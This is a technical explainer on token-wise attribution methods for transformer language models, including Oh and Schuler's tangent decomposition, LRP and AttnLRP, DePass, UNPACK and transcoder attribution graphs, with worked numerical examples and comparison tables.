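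| Source | Supplies to the input | Term in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | 1.5 | 1.625 |
| Token B | −0.5 | −0.542 |
| Intercept | | −0.242 |
| Total | 1 | 0.841 |

Multiplying each term by the neuron's column of $W_{out}$ gives the vectors that enter the stream.

The same reasoning covers the whole network. Once one fixes the normalisation scales, attention weights and slopes, every step is a linear map plus a constant. If the vectors add up to the true stream before a step, they still do after it, provided the constants go to the bias vector. After the final normalisation, taking dot products with the unembedding vector $u_w$ gives

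$$\text{logit}_w = \sum_{k=1}^{t} u_w\cdot\hat{x}_{t,k} + u_w\cdot\hat{\beta}_t$$

Oh and Schuler use these terms to compute ΔLP for each input token.

### What makes the sum exact

Oh and Schuler describe the decomposition as exact whenever the activation function is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning it has a slope except at isolated points such as ReLU's corner at zero. The abstract of Oh's talk on the same work, Ohio State University's *Byung-Doh Oh on decomposing autoregressive LM hidden states*, gives the narrower condition that the function is piecewise linear.

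The broader condition is enough to make the sum exact. Any slope would also give an exact sum, because the intercept is whatever remains. With a slope of 0.5, the GELU neuron's terms would be 0.75 and −0.25, the intercept would be 0.341, and the total would still be 0.841. Exactness is therefore not a reason to choose the tangent over another line.

Piecewise linearity matters because, on either side of zero, the tangent to ReLU is the function itself, so it still gives the right output when the neuron's input changes a little. The tangent to GELU is right only where it touches the curve, and becomes less accurate as the input moves away.

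Rounding limits the precision of the sum. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) computed a related decomposition, using one matrix for each input token to map the token's embedding to its contribution to the model's final output vector. For several Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the contributions added up to the true output with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit. Golden later reduced the error to below $10^{-13}$ with 64-bit arithmetic in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*. Errors much larger than these probably indicate a bug.

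Even a slightly different prompt requires new matrices. Golden also tried the ordinary Jacobian, the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to the embeddings, with nothing frozen. Multiplying it by the embeddings gave a result far from the true output, because ordinary derivatives include the effects of changing the attention weights and normalisation scales, and the product has no intercept to make up the difference.

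### Subtracting a term is not removing the token

ΔLP is calculated from the logits of a single run, so it does not measure what would happen without a token. Oh and Schuler do speak of ablating a token's contribution, but if the token were absent, the neurons, attention weights and scales would have different values.

Suppose token A adds 3 to the input of a ReLU neuron and token B adds −1. The total input is 2, so the slope is 1 and the output is 2. A's term is therefore 3 and B's is −1. But removing A leaves an input of −1 and an output of zero, so the output falls by 2, not 3. The table compares the terms with the effects of actually removing the tokens for this neuron, for the GELU neuron above, and for a ReLU neuron that is off.

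| Neuron | Token | Supplies | Term | Fall in output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, output 2 | A | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| | B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| GELU, output 0.841 | A | 1.5 | 1.625 | 0.996 |
| | B | −0.5 | −0.542 | −0.558 |
| ReLU, output 0 | A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| | B | −4 | 0 | −3 |

In the last case the tangent is flat, so both tokens get zero credit, even though token B switches the neuron off and removing it would raise the output from 0 to 3. A token that affects the prediction by switching neurons off may therefore get no credit for that effect.

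No other rule could remove this discrepancy entirely. For the first ReLU neuron, the effects of actually removing each input are 2 and −1, which sum to 1, while the output is 2. Terms that matched both effects would therefore not add up to the output.

Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, raise a related objection to using the tangent for individual tokens. Its slope depends on everything at the position, so each token's term also depends on the other tokens. In the GELU example, suppose B supplied −2.5 instead of −0.5. The pre-activation would be −1, where GELU's slope is −0.083. A would still supply 1.5, but its term would change from 1.625 to −0.125.

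Freezing the attention weights can hide even larger effects. When an induction head copies "Potter" after a new "Harry", it relies on the earlier "Harry" to find the right position. The decomposition treats the attention weight as fixed and follows only the content the head moves, which comes mostly from "Potter". The earlier "Harry" may get almost no credit, although the copying would fail without it.

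Despite these examples, the terms still accurately describe the actual run. They show which tokens supplied the content that reached the logit, given where the heads attended and which neurons were active.

### What the bias term hides

The bias term $\beta_t$ changes with the prompt, because the learned biases in it pass through attention weights, slopes and normalisation scales that depend on the prompt. Oh and Schuler therefore call it "bias-like", and say that it collects contributions that are hard to assign to any one position.

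The bias term includes the thresholds of neurons. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −2 and receives 3 from its only token, so it outputs 1. The split assigns 3 to the token and −2 to the bias term. The token therefore looks three times as important as it would if measured by the change in the neuron's output.

The bias term also includes the intercepts of the tangents. For GELU, the intercept at pre-activation $y$ works out as

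$$-\frac{y^2 e^{-y^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

which is never positive and never below −0.294. Each intercept is small, but a layer has thousands of neurons, and their intercepts can add up in the direction of a particular token. ReLU has no intercepts at all. The OPT models used in Oh and Schuler's experiments have ReLU neurons, so in their results this part of the bias term was zero. It would not be in GPT-2, which uses GELU.

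Many newer models have gated MLPs, in which each activation is the product of a gate $\phi(y)$ and a second number $v$, and both $y$ and $v$ depend on the tokens. Oh and Schuler's formula covers only MLPs without gates. One can extend the tangent to the product, but the split becomes hard to interpret. Suppose $\phi$ is Swish, a smooth function close to GELU, with $y = 3$ and $v = 2$. The activation is 5.72. The tokens' terms add up to 12.24, with 6.53 through the gate and 5.72 through $v$, and the intercept, which is part of the bias term, is −6.53. The terms still sum to the activation, but the split attributes more than twice the neuron's output to the tokens and offsets the excess in the bias term.

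Golden avoids this by freezing the gate at its actual value and treating only $v$ as variable. The linear layers in these models also have no biases, so the tokens account for the whole output. However, this method does not credit tokens for their role in opening the gate.

The tokens' terms may not be specific to the prompt even when the bias term is small. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern among model components when they traced credit backwards through GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They compared the original prompts with matching ones that had no repeated name for the model to detect. In layers 2 to 6, the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the matching prompts. Components in the first layer appeared about as often in both. Chen and colleagues suggest that these components act like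 a bias, contributing regardless of the task. Comparing a token's term between two similar prompts can show whether it too is mostly a constant contribution.

The bias term's contribution is therefore worth reporting next to those of the tokens. If it is large compared with the score being explained, percentages calculated from the tokens alone will be misleading.

### Memory and computing time

The decomposition keeps one vector for every pair of position and input token, whereas an ordinary forward pass keeps one per position. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore requires about a thousand times as much memory for the stream. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) stores vectors in the same arrangement, as an array of size $N\times N\times D$ for $N$ tokens and a stream of width $D$.

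In OPT-125M, whose stream has 768 numbers at each position, the ordinary stream for 1,000 tokens takes about 3 MB in 32-bit arithmetic, and the full array takes about 3 GB. In Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 numbers in 16-bit arithmetic, they take about 8 MB and 8 GB. Nearly half of the array's entries are always zero, because a position can't contain information from later tokens, so those entries could be left out to save memory. Only the current layer has to be in memory. But doubling the length of the prompt quadruples the size of the array, so at 10,000 tokens the Llama array would take over 800 GB. The MLPs take even more memory while they are running, because their hidden layers are wider than the stream.

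Oh and Schuler acknowledge that their method is slower than an ordinary pass, partly because standard software is highly optimised for undivided matrix multiplications. Because the frozen network is linear, there are two ways to reduce the memory it uses.

An analyst can run the model once, save the attention weights, scales and slopes, and then send each input token's vectors through the network separately. The stream then takes no more memory than in an ordinary pass, but a 1,000-token prompt needs 1,000 extra passes. The saved attention weights also take up about 2 GB for Llama-3.1-8B at this length.

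If the score is a single logit or logit difference, one backward pass is enough to compute the tokens' terms. The analyst computes the gradient of the score with respect to the embeddings, treating attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants. The dot product of a token's embedding with its gradient is then exactly the token's term, because the gradient is multiplied by the same slopes as the vectors. This doesn't work for ΔLP, which depends on what the token adds to every logit in the vocabulary.

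Building a complete matrix for every token, as Golden does, takes much longer. With Llama 3.2 3B on a 24 GB graphics card, it took about 10 seconds for a sequence of eight tokens. Golden uses the matrices to study which directions in the embeddings matter, which isn't necessary for scoring the tokens.

### Which words mattered to OPT-125M

Oh and Schuler applied the method to the smallest of Meta's Open Pre-trained Transformer models, which has about 125 million parameters and was small even for 2023. They used English text from two collections that linguists had annotated by hand. The annotations in the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank show grammatical structure. Those in CoNLL-2012, which covers news, magazines, telephone calls, blogs and the Bible, also show which expressions refer to the same person or thing.

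They first checked whether ΔLP just reproduces older measures of importance. Over 163 million pairs of context token and predicted token in CoNLL-2012, and 26 million in the Wall Street Journal text, ΔLP correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient size. Among the attention weights, those of the first layer correlated best, which makes sense because attention there operates on tokens that haven't yet been mixed with information from other tokens. The weak correlations show that ΔLP measures something different, but not that it measures importance better. They are weak partly because ΔLP can be negative and the other measures can't.

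Oh and Schuler next examined what the most important context words have in common. They took the context word with the highest ΔLP for each of 162,882 predicted words and fitted a linear regression to these ΔLP values. The baseline regression included the predicted word's position in the text, its log-probability and the distance between the two words. They then added four predictors one at a time, always choosing the one that improved the fit most.

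Two of these measure association as pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. One counts adjacent words and the other counts words in the same document. The remaining predictors indicate whether the two words have a direct grammatical relation and whether they belong to expressions that refer to the same thing. The table gives the gain in log-likelihood from each predictor.

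| Predictor | Added alone to the baseline | Added in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Association, adjacent words | 6,151 | 6,151 |
| Association, same document | 5,076 | 3,195 |
| Grammatical relation | 3,860 | 1,982 |
| Same referent | 239 | 26 |

Oh and Schuler conclude that the model relies mainly on associations between words, such as "medical" with "hospital", and less on grammar and reference. This ranking is clear, but grammar still added a good deal to the regression after both kinds of association were included. Its effect was about half as large as without them, so grammar and association overlap.

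The word "mainly" also applies only to the four predictors they tested. In an ordinary linear regression with this many observations, the combined gain would correspond to explaining about 13% of the variance that the baseline left unexplained. So most of the variation in how much the top word matters has some other cause.

In the regression, more distant words had higher ΔLP. Oh and Schuler take this as a sign that the model can use words from far back, and that such words contribute a lot when it does. But their data selection may exaggerate the effect. A distant word enters the regression only if it contributes more than every other word in the context, which may require an unusually large contribution.

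In the last experiment, they reversed the question and used ΔLP to guess grammatical relations in the Wall Street Journal text. If a word had relations with two earlier words in its sentence, for example, they picked the two earlier words with the highest ΔLP and counted how many were correct. The table compares this with picking earlier words at random.

| Relation | Highest ΔLP | Random | Average PMI, adjacent words |
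|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and noun | 82.6% | 36.0% | 4.36 |
| Parts of a compound | 80.4% | 39.6% | 4.97 |
| Verb and direct object | 70.4% | 22.0% | 0.91 |
| Subject and verb | 61.2% | 39.8% | 1.38 |
| Determiner and noun | 52.0% | 36.5% | 1.51 |
| All relations | 56.2% | 29.2% | 1.11 |

Precision was highest for the relations with the strongest associations, which fits the regression. Direct objects are an exception, with high precision despite a low average PMI. Random choice is a weak baseline. Adjectives and the parts of compounds are usually next to the noun, so picking the nearest word would have been a stronger one.

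To study coreference, Oh and Schuler checked whether the context word with the highest ΔLP belonged to an earlier mention of the same thing. It did in 38.2% of cases, against 28.7% for a baseline that picks the most recent word of the same part of speech. For singular proper nouns, ΔLP scored 61.2% and the baseline 23.2%, but for personal pronouns ΔLP did worse than the baseline, at 26.6% against 36.8%. This difference tracks how often the words repeat, since 68.8% of the singular proper nouns repeated the main word of an earlier mention, compared with 30.9% of the personal pronouns. When the model has to predict a word that has already occurred, the earlier occurrence supplies much of the prediction. Oh and Schuler point out that induction heads would be expected to produce this pattern.

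Oh and Schuler infer that association and verbatim repetition may explain much of the apparent link between language models and syntax or coreference. But the decomposition freezes the attention weights. An earlier "Mary" might make "she" more likely by changing where later heads attend, and "Mary" would get no credit for that. So the low scores for pronouns don't prove that their antecedents had little influence. Oh and Schuler limit their conclusions to English, and it is an open question whether the results hold for models thousands of times larger.

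### Later uses of token-wise vectors

Mickus and Vázquez adapted the decomposition to translation models, which encode a source sentence and generate the translation one token at a time. They used Oh and Schuler's tangents but combined the token terms into one for the source sentence and one for the translation so far, with a third term for the biases. They compared each term's length and direction with those of the full vector.

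They expected these measurements to depend on what a model had learned and not on its random seed. To test this, they trained three Russian–English models that differed only in their seed, along with models that translated from more languages. The measurements sometimes varied more between runs of the same task than between tasks. They tracked translation quality over a whole test set but were less informative about individual sentences. One model's split may therefore not generalise, even to another model with the same architecture and training data.

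Hong and colleagues carry token-wise vectors through much larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B. Like Oh and Schuler, they freeze attention weights and scales, but they divide each neuron's output among the tokens by a different rule, which leaves no intercept. To test the scores, they masked the highest-scoring tokens and ran the model again. On factual questions and the indirect-object task in Llama-2-13B, masking them lowered the probability of the right answer more than masking the tokens chosen by gradient or attention methods. When they kept only the highest-scoring tokens, all the methods did about equally well, though those based on attention did slightly better.

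They also used the vectors to find misleading words in a prompt. They trained a linear classifier to recognise untruthful content in the stream, then split its score by input token. This works because the score, like a logit, is a dot product. An earlier method, TACS, scores the stream at each position without tracing it back to the input. Hong and colleagues masked the same number of tokens with both methods and measured how often the model answered correctly.

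| Model and test | No false information | False information | TACS masking | Token-wise masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 60.6% | 3.3% | 16.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, CounterFact | 72.2% | 9.5% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 83.6% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2-7B, TruthfulQA | 77.2% | 47.3% | 68.4% | 64.9% |

Token-wise masking did better in ten of the twelve comparisons (six models on two tests), all except those of the two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA. The large gains on CounterFact suggest that separating the tokens identifies misleading words better than scoring mixed positions does. It is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the rule for the MLPs, because Hong and colleagues did not run this test with the tangent instead.

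## Other rules for dividing credit through nonlinear layers

A neuron's output determines the total credit its inputs share, but not how to divide it. If two tokens feed a neuron whose output is 0.841, then 0.8 and 0.041 is an exact split, and so is 100 and −99.159. With $n$ tokens, one can choose $n-1$ of the shares freely and set the last so that the total matches the output. The tangent rule, which multiplies what each token supplies by the slope of the activation function, is only one way to divide the credit.

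In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) use "conservation" to mean that total credit stays the same from layer to layer. They note that many rules satisfy this requirement, and that a faithful rule should also approximate the original function as closely as possible. Published rules differ mainly in how they approximate the function and what they hold fixed.

### A line through the origin

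*DecompX* (2023), which presents a method tested on BERT, replaces the tangent with the straight line from the origin to the neuron's actual point on the curve. If the neuron's pre-activation is $y$ and token $k$ supplies $y_k$ of it, the token's term is

$$y_k\,\frac{\phi(y)}{y}$$

The $y_k$ add up to $y$, so the terms add up to the output $\phi(y)$ with no intercept. This suits ReLU and GELU, whose curves pass through the origin. *DecompX* still has to assign the biases to tokens, and it divides each bias among them according to the absolute values of their dot products with it.

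The line and the tangent coincide for ReLU but not for GELU, as the table shows for two GELU neurons. The last column shows how much the neuron's output falls when the token is actually removed.

| Pre-activation | Source | Supplies | Tangent | Line through the origin | Fall if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Token A | 1.5 | 1.625 | 1.262 | 0.996 |
| | Token B | −0.5 | −0.542 | −0.421 | −0.558 |
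| | Intercept | | −0.242 | 0 | |
| −1 | Token A | 1.5 | −0.125 | 0.238 | −0.143 |
| | Token B | −2.5 | 0.208 | −0.397 | −1.558 |
| | Intercept | | −0.242 | 0 | |

For the first neuron, the line is closer to the effect of removing A, and the tangent is closer to the effect of removing B. For the second, each rule gets one sign wrong. GELU falls slightly before it rises, and its tangent at −1 slopes downwards, so the tangent gives A the right sign but B the wrong one. The line's slope for GELU is always between 0 and 1, so each token's credit has the same sign as its contribution to the neuron's input. That makes the credit easier to interpret, but here it means A is credited with raising the output when it lowered it.

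The same line appears in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that began with image classifiers and passes credit backwards from the score to the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual rules. An activation function passes its credit back unchanged, and a linear layer divides each output's credit in proportion to what each input contributed. Together, these rules give a token the fraction $y_k/y$ of the neuron's credit.

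### Gates and other products

The tangent rule's overcounting in gated MLPs is easiest to see with a linear gate. Suppose a neuron outputs $uv$, where token A supplies all of the gate value $u = 3$ and token B supplies all of the second input $v = 2$. The output is 6.

| Rule | Token A | Token B | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| Gate $u$ frozen | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Half to each factor | 3 | 3 | 0 |

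For a plain product like this, the tangent terms always add up to twice the output, and the intercept is minus the output. Golden's frozen gate gives A no credit, but removing either token would reduce the output to zero, so B should get no more credit than A.

AttnLRP gives each of the two factors half the credit. Averaging over the two orders of adding the tokens gives the same split, because whichever token is added second raises the output from 0 to 6.

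An attention head also multiplies the attention weight by the value vector. Earlier versions of LRP for transformers treat the weight as a constant, so all the credit goes through the value. AttnLRP sends half the credit to the weight, then back through the softmax to the queries and keys. It could therefore credit the earlier "Harry" that helps an induction head find "Potter", which those earlier versions mostly miss.

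At the softmax, AttnLRP multiplies each attention score by its gradient, which doesn't conserve the total credit. Arras and colleagues justify the loss by comparing it to a bias, since a softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. The loss can be large. Suppose a head attends to two positions, where the first adds 1 to the predicted token's logit per unit of attention and the second adds nothing. If their attention scores are 2 and 0, the first position's weight is 0.881. AttnLRP passes 0.440 to the value and 0.105 to the scores, and the other 0.335 is lost. With scores of 6 and 0, the weight is 0.998, but only 0.007 goes to the scores and 0.491 is lost. So when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, the tokens that caused this get almost no credit for it.

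Arras and colleagues compared these methods and ALTI-Logit, by Ferrando and colleagues, on subject–verb agreement in about 29,000 natural sentences. They split the logit difference between the singular and plural verb forms and checked how highly each method ranked the subject. The table gives the average inverse rank, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
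|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP, attention frozen | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

The best method differs between GPT-2 and Llama, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Llama's gated MLPs, which GPT-2 lacks, can't fully explain the difference, because AttnLRP also beat LRP on BERT, which has no gates. A rule validated on one family of models may therefore not work on another.

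In the same study, Arras and colleagues correct an error in Ferrando and colleagues' agreement test, which had counted the first subject in a sentence as the evidence even when the verb had a different subject. With the right labels, they put ALTI-Logit's score for GPT-2 Small at 0.81, compared with about 0.60 in the original test.

LRP and AttnLRP each need one forward pass and one backward pass. Memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers, according to LXT, the software library for AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues found a simpler implementation that detaches parts of the network from the gradient calculation and then multiplies gradients by activations. It gives the same scores and ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

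### DePass: carrying components forward

DePass, the method of Hong and colleagues, differs from Oh and Schuler's decomposition in how it handles the MLPs. It freezes every neuron's activation and shares the neuron's output among the tokens with a softmax:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{y_k}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

Token $k$ receives the fraction $\alpha_k$ of the neuron's output, and the fractions add up to one. For the GELU neuron at pre-activation 1, token A gets 0.741 and token B gets 0.100. B's share is positive although B lowered the pre-activation.

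The rule also gives credit to tokens that supplied nothing, since $e^0$ is 1. If the same neuron is at the end of a 100-token prompt and the other 98 tokens supply zero, those 98 together get about 95% of its output. Each gets 0.008, more than B's 0.005. Any implementation has to exclude tokens after the neuron's position, because otherwise they would get shares too.

Another consequence is that a word's score depends on whether one scores its tokens separately or together. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the two tokens of "Catalonia" score 6.16 and 1.27, a sum of 7.43, but the word scores 6.38 when carried through the network as a single component. The totals over the whole prompt are almost identical because the other words' scores change to make up the difference. With the tangent or the line through the origin, a word's score would equal the sum of its tokens' scores.

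Despite these oddities, the softmax rule did best when Hong and colleagues compared it with two others on factual prompts in Llama-2-7B. One alternative subtracts the smallest $y_k$ from every $y_k$, then divides credit in proportion to the results. The other divides credit in proportion to the original $y_k$, which appears to be the rule that uses the line through the origin. The table shows how far the right answer's probability fell when the team masked the highest-scoring tokens, and when they kept only those tokens.

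| Rule | Top 10% masked | Top 30% masked | Only top 50% kept | Only top 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.8% | 94.0% | 81.6% | 43.5% |
| Minimum subtracted | 64.8% | 85.7% | 87.7% | 54.9% |
| Proportional | 59.4% | 77.5% | 92.3% | 71.6% |

A good ranking should produce large falls in the first two columns and small ones in the last two. The softmax rule does best in all four. But masking tests only the order of the tokens, not the sizes of their scores. If the rule divided every MLP's contribution almost equally among the tokens, it would add about the same amount to each token's score, and the attention path would determine the order. So this comparison can't rule out that the rule does well partly because its MLP shares barely affect the order.

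The scores also depend on the target, as they should. For "The capital of France is", "capital" contributes 8.94 to the logit of "Paris" and "France" contributes 5.06. For "known", they contribute 6.00 and 1.80. "Capital" has the highest score for both targets, but "France" contributes more to the difference between the two logits (3.26, against 2.94 for "capital").

The split can start at any layer, with any vectors that add up to the stream. Hong and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the language of a prompt, then divided the stream of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15 into the part along the directions the classifier used and the remainder. They carried both parts to the final layer and decoded them separately. For a question about the native language of the mathematician Stieltjes, the classifier's part gave words like "nicht" and "keine" when the prompt was in German, while the remainder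 gave "Dutch" for English, French and German prompts.

Starting DePass from neurons is much faster than ablating them one at a time. For the 11,008 neurons of one MLP in Llama-2-7B, DePass took 7.2 seconds and ablation took 321. With smaller Llama models, DePass was 60 to 81 times faster. But ablation also captures changes in attention and in later activations, which DePass does not. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that DePass follows only the content that heads move and does not explain where they attend. Splitting the attention scores by token in the same way would produce a term for every pair of tokens.

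### UNPACK: sending credit backwards

Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, does give credit for where heads attend. It rests on the observation that heads and MLPs both select from a set of vectors and add up what they select. A head selects source positions using its attention weights, and an MLP selects columns of its output matrix using its neurons' activations. UNPACK keeps these selections at their forward-pass values and works backwards:

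1. It gives each component its direct contribution to the centred logit or logit difference.
2. It divides a component's credit among the source positions or neurons, according to how much each wrote in the target direction. Further back, it uses the direction of the block's own output instead.
3. It divides a neuron's credit among the earlier components in proportion to what they supplied to its pre-activation. For a head, it sends a third of the credit through the key, a third through the query and a third through the value, and divides each third in proportion to what earlier components supplied there.
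4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the credit reaches the embeddings.

Giving the value, key and query a third of the credit each is a convention. AttnLRP's rule of halving credit at each product would give the value a half and the key and query a quarter each, not counting the credit lost at the softmax.

Proportional shares become unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute 3 and −2.9, their shares are 30 and −29, and errors of this size multiply over many layers. UNPACK therefore keeps the denominator at or above 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions. For the GELU neuron fed 1.5 and −0.5, this raises the denominator from 1 to 1.6. A then receives 0.789 of the 0.841 credit, B receives −0.263, and the remaining 0.315 is lost.

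Accepting this loss improved the scores when Chen and colleagues ran their token-masking test on 15 short texts with different floors. With no floor, which conserves credit exactly, the scores did better than chance on only 53% of the texts, where random scores would achieve 50%. With any floor of 0.2 or higher, they did better than chance on all 15.

The main token test ran GPT-2 Small on 300 sentences. Chen and colleagues set the token embeddings to zero one after another, once starting from the highest-scoring token and once from the lowest, and measured the area between the two resulting curves for the predicted token's probability.

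| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 |
| LRP, attention frozen | 0.049 |
| Random | −0.001 |

Information Flow Routes, an earlier method by Ferrando and Voita, produces scores that are never negative and don't depend on which predicted token is being explained. Its tie with UNPACK suggests that the test mostly measures how well a method finds influential tokens, and is a weak check of whether the method correctly divides the credit for a particular prediction.

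The choice of which score to explain mattered more than the choice of method. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, and when Chen and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain the raw logit, its ranking was in the right direction on only 6% of the sentences. The table shows AttnLRP's result for the centred logit.

UNPACK can also start from any head and rank its inputs. Chen and colleagues used this to check Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. Among the name movers' query inputs, UNPACK always found at least one of the four heads that steer them away from the repeated name, with a median rank of 1. Among their key inputs, it found at least one of the four in 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10. It recovered two other connections from the circuit almost as clearly as the query connection. These ranks exclude heads in the first layer.

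Freezing attention lowers the measured suppression on this task. On matching prompts without a repeated name, a name gets a lot of credit for predicting itself, because heads copy it. When a name is repeated, the circuit should cancel most of that credit at the second mention. Measured against the credit that an unrelated name gets from the same position, the share of copying cancelled is 109% under UNPACK, 89% under AttnLRP and 67% under LRP with frozen attention. The correct figure is unknown, so Chen and colleagues don't claim that the highest is the most accurate. But the ordering makes sense, because part of the suppression works by changing where the name movers attend.

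The main difficulty is that first-layer components receive bias-like credit, which remains on prompts without the task. Head 0.8 supplies 13.3% of the credit entering the name movers on indirect-object prompts and 13.6% on the matching prompts with no repeated name. By contrast, head 3.0, which detects duplicate names, supplies 4.4% of the credit entering the four heads that redirect the name movers on indirect-object prompts and 0.2% on the matching prompts. An analyst who looked only at the indirect-object prompts would conclude that the first layer matters most to the task.

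Chen and colleagues had no suitable matching prompts to use as a control for a task where GPT-2 must complete a span of years with a later year, so they left out the first layer. The groups of components that earlier research had identified ranked in the top four of 17 to 60 candidates without the first layer, and between 4th and 10th with it.

Chen and colleagues also tested scores for how strongly one component affects the inputs of later ones. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they subtracted each selected component from the inputs of later attention blocks or MLPs and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the scores and this drop in performance was between 0.72 and 0.96. This strongly supports the scores but not the rules above, because the scores are computed before any credit is divided.

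### Replacing the MLPs with learned features

Attribution graphs trace credit between the features of a transcoder instead of through the MLP's original neurons. A transcoder is a wider network trained to imitate an MLP using features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the run they are explaining. Each active feature's pre-activation is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, the embeddings and fixed terms.

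The transcoder never matches the MLP perfectly, so Ameisen and colleagues add the difference back as an error node, which keeps the model's output exact for the prompt being analyzed. Credit that reaches an error node stops there because the graph doesn't show what produced the error. The features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but the explanation partly describes the transcoder rather than the MLP. Training a transcoder also takes far more computation than any of the other methods here.

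Hong and colleagues also use learned features, but they leave the model's MLPs in place and split a feature's activation by input token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a feature for climate change had an activation of 15.7 at the word "change" in "climate change". DePass attributed 16.5 to "climate" and only 0.6 to "change" itself, with smaller positive and negative terms from other words. Using learned features changes what is being explained, but the way credit is divided still depends on the softmax rule.

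### What each method holds fixed

All the methods in the table also freeze the normalisation scales.

| Method | What else it freezes | Where leftover terms go | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent rule (Oh and Schuler) | Attention weights, slope of each neuron | A bias term | One vector per token at every position, or one backward pass for a single logit |
| *DecompX* | Attention weights, ratio of each neuron's output to its input | Shared among the tokens | One vector per token at every position |
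| DePass (Hong and colleagues) | Attention weights, neuron activations | None | One vector per token or component at every position |
| ALTI-Logit (Ferrando and colleagues) | Attention weights | MLP outputs stay undivided | Two forward passes |
| LRP | Attention weights, ratio of each neuron's output to its input | Absorbed by the biases | One forward and one backward pass |
| AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues) | Ratio of each neuron's output to its input | Absorbed by the biases and the softmax | One forward and one backward pass |
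| UNPACK (Chen and colleagues) | Attention weights and neuron activations, though credit passes to what determined them | Dropped, along with credit lost to the floor | One forward pass, then work that grows with the square of the number of layers |
| Attribution graphs (Ameisen and colleagues) | Attention weights, transcoder errors | Error nodes and feature biases | Training the transcoders, then a backward pass for each feature |

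## Adding contributions over several output tokens with the chain rule

All of these rules apply to a single predicted token, but most answers are longer. A surname may take two or three tokens, and a sentence may take thirty. If the score is a log-probability, an analyst can explain each token separately and add the results, because the log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

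### From one token to a whole answer

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the tokens of the answer and $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before $y_t$. The probability of the answer is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The same is true if one subtracts a context word's contribution from the logits at every step. The answer's log-probability with the contribution and its log-probability without it are both sums over the steps, so their difference is too:

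$$\Delta\text{LP}_k(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Delta\text{LP}_k(y_t)$$

Oh and Schuler use the chain rule whenever the predicted word has more than one token. Suppose a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and that subtracting one context word's contribution reduces these to 0.125 and 0.4.

| | First token | Second token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
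| Probability after subtraction | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Ratio | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| ΔLP in bits | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The context word contributes 2 bits to the first token and 1 bit to the second. The ratio for the whole answer is 0.4/0.05 = 8, or 3 bits, which equals the sum of the two contributions.

We can add ΔLP values over steps without choosing an order. Within a step, the values for different context words still don't add up, because they share a softmax. The second step is also conditioned on the answer's first token, whether or not the context word helped produce it, so the 1 bit excludes any influence through that token.

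The rule also applies to part of an output. To explain a date in the middle of a paragraph, the analyst treats everything before the date as context and adds up only the scores for the date's tokens.

### The procedure for a fixed answer

The analyst needs only one run of the model over the prompt and the answer together:

1. Append the answer's tokens to the prompt and run the model, saving the same vectors as for a single prediction.
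2. For each answer token, go to the position just before it, where the model predicted it. For the first answer token, this is the last position of the prompt.
3. Split the prediction there, using that token's unembedding vector and the normalisation divisor saved at that position.
4. Add each component's or context token's scores over the steps.

This run reproduces the states the model had while generating, apart from rounding, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Each attention head counts as one component across all positions, so its total is the sum of its scores at all the predicting positions. Answer tokens also become context for later ones, so the first answer token contributes to the prediction of the second. A chart that shows only the prompt's tokens leaves out such contributions.

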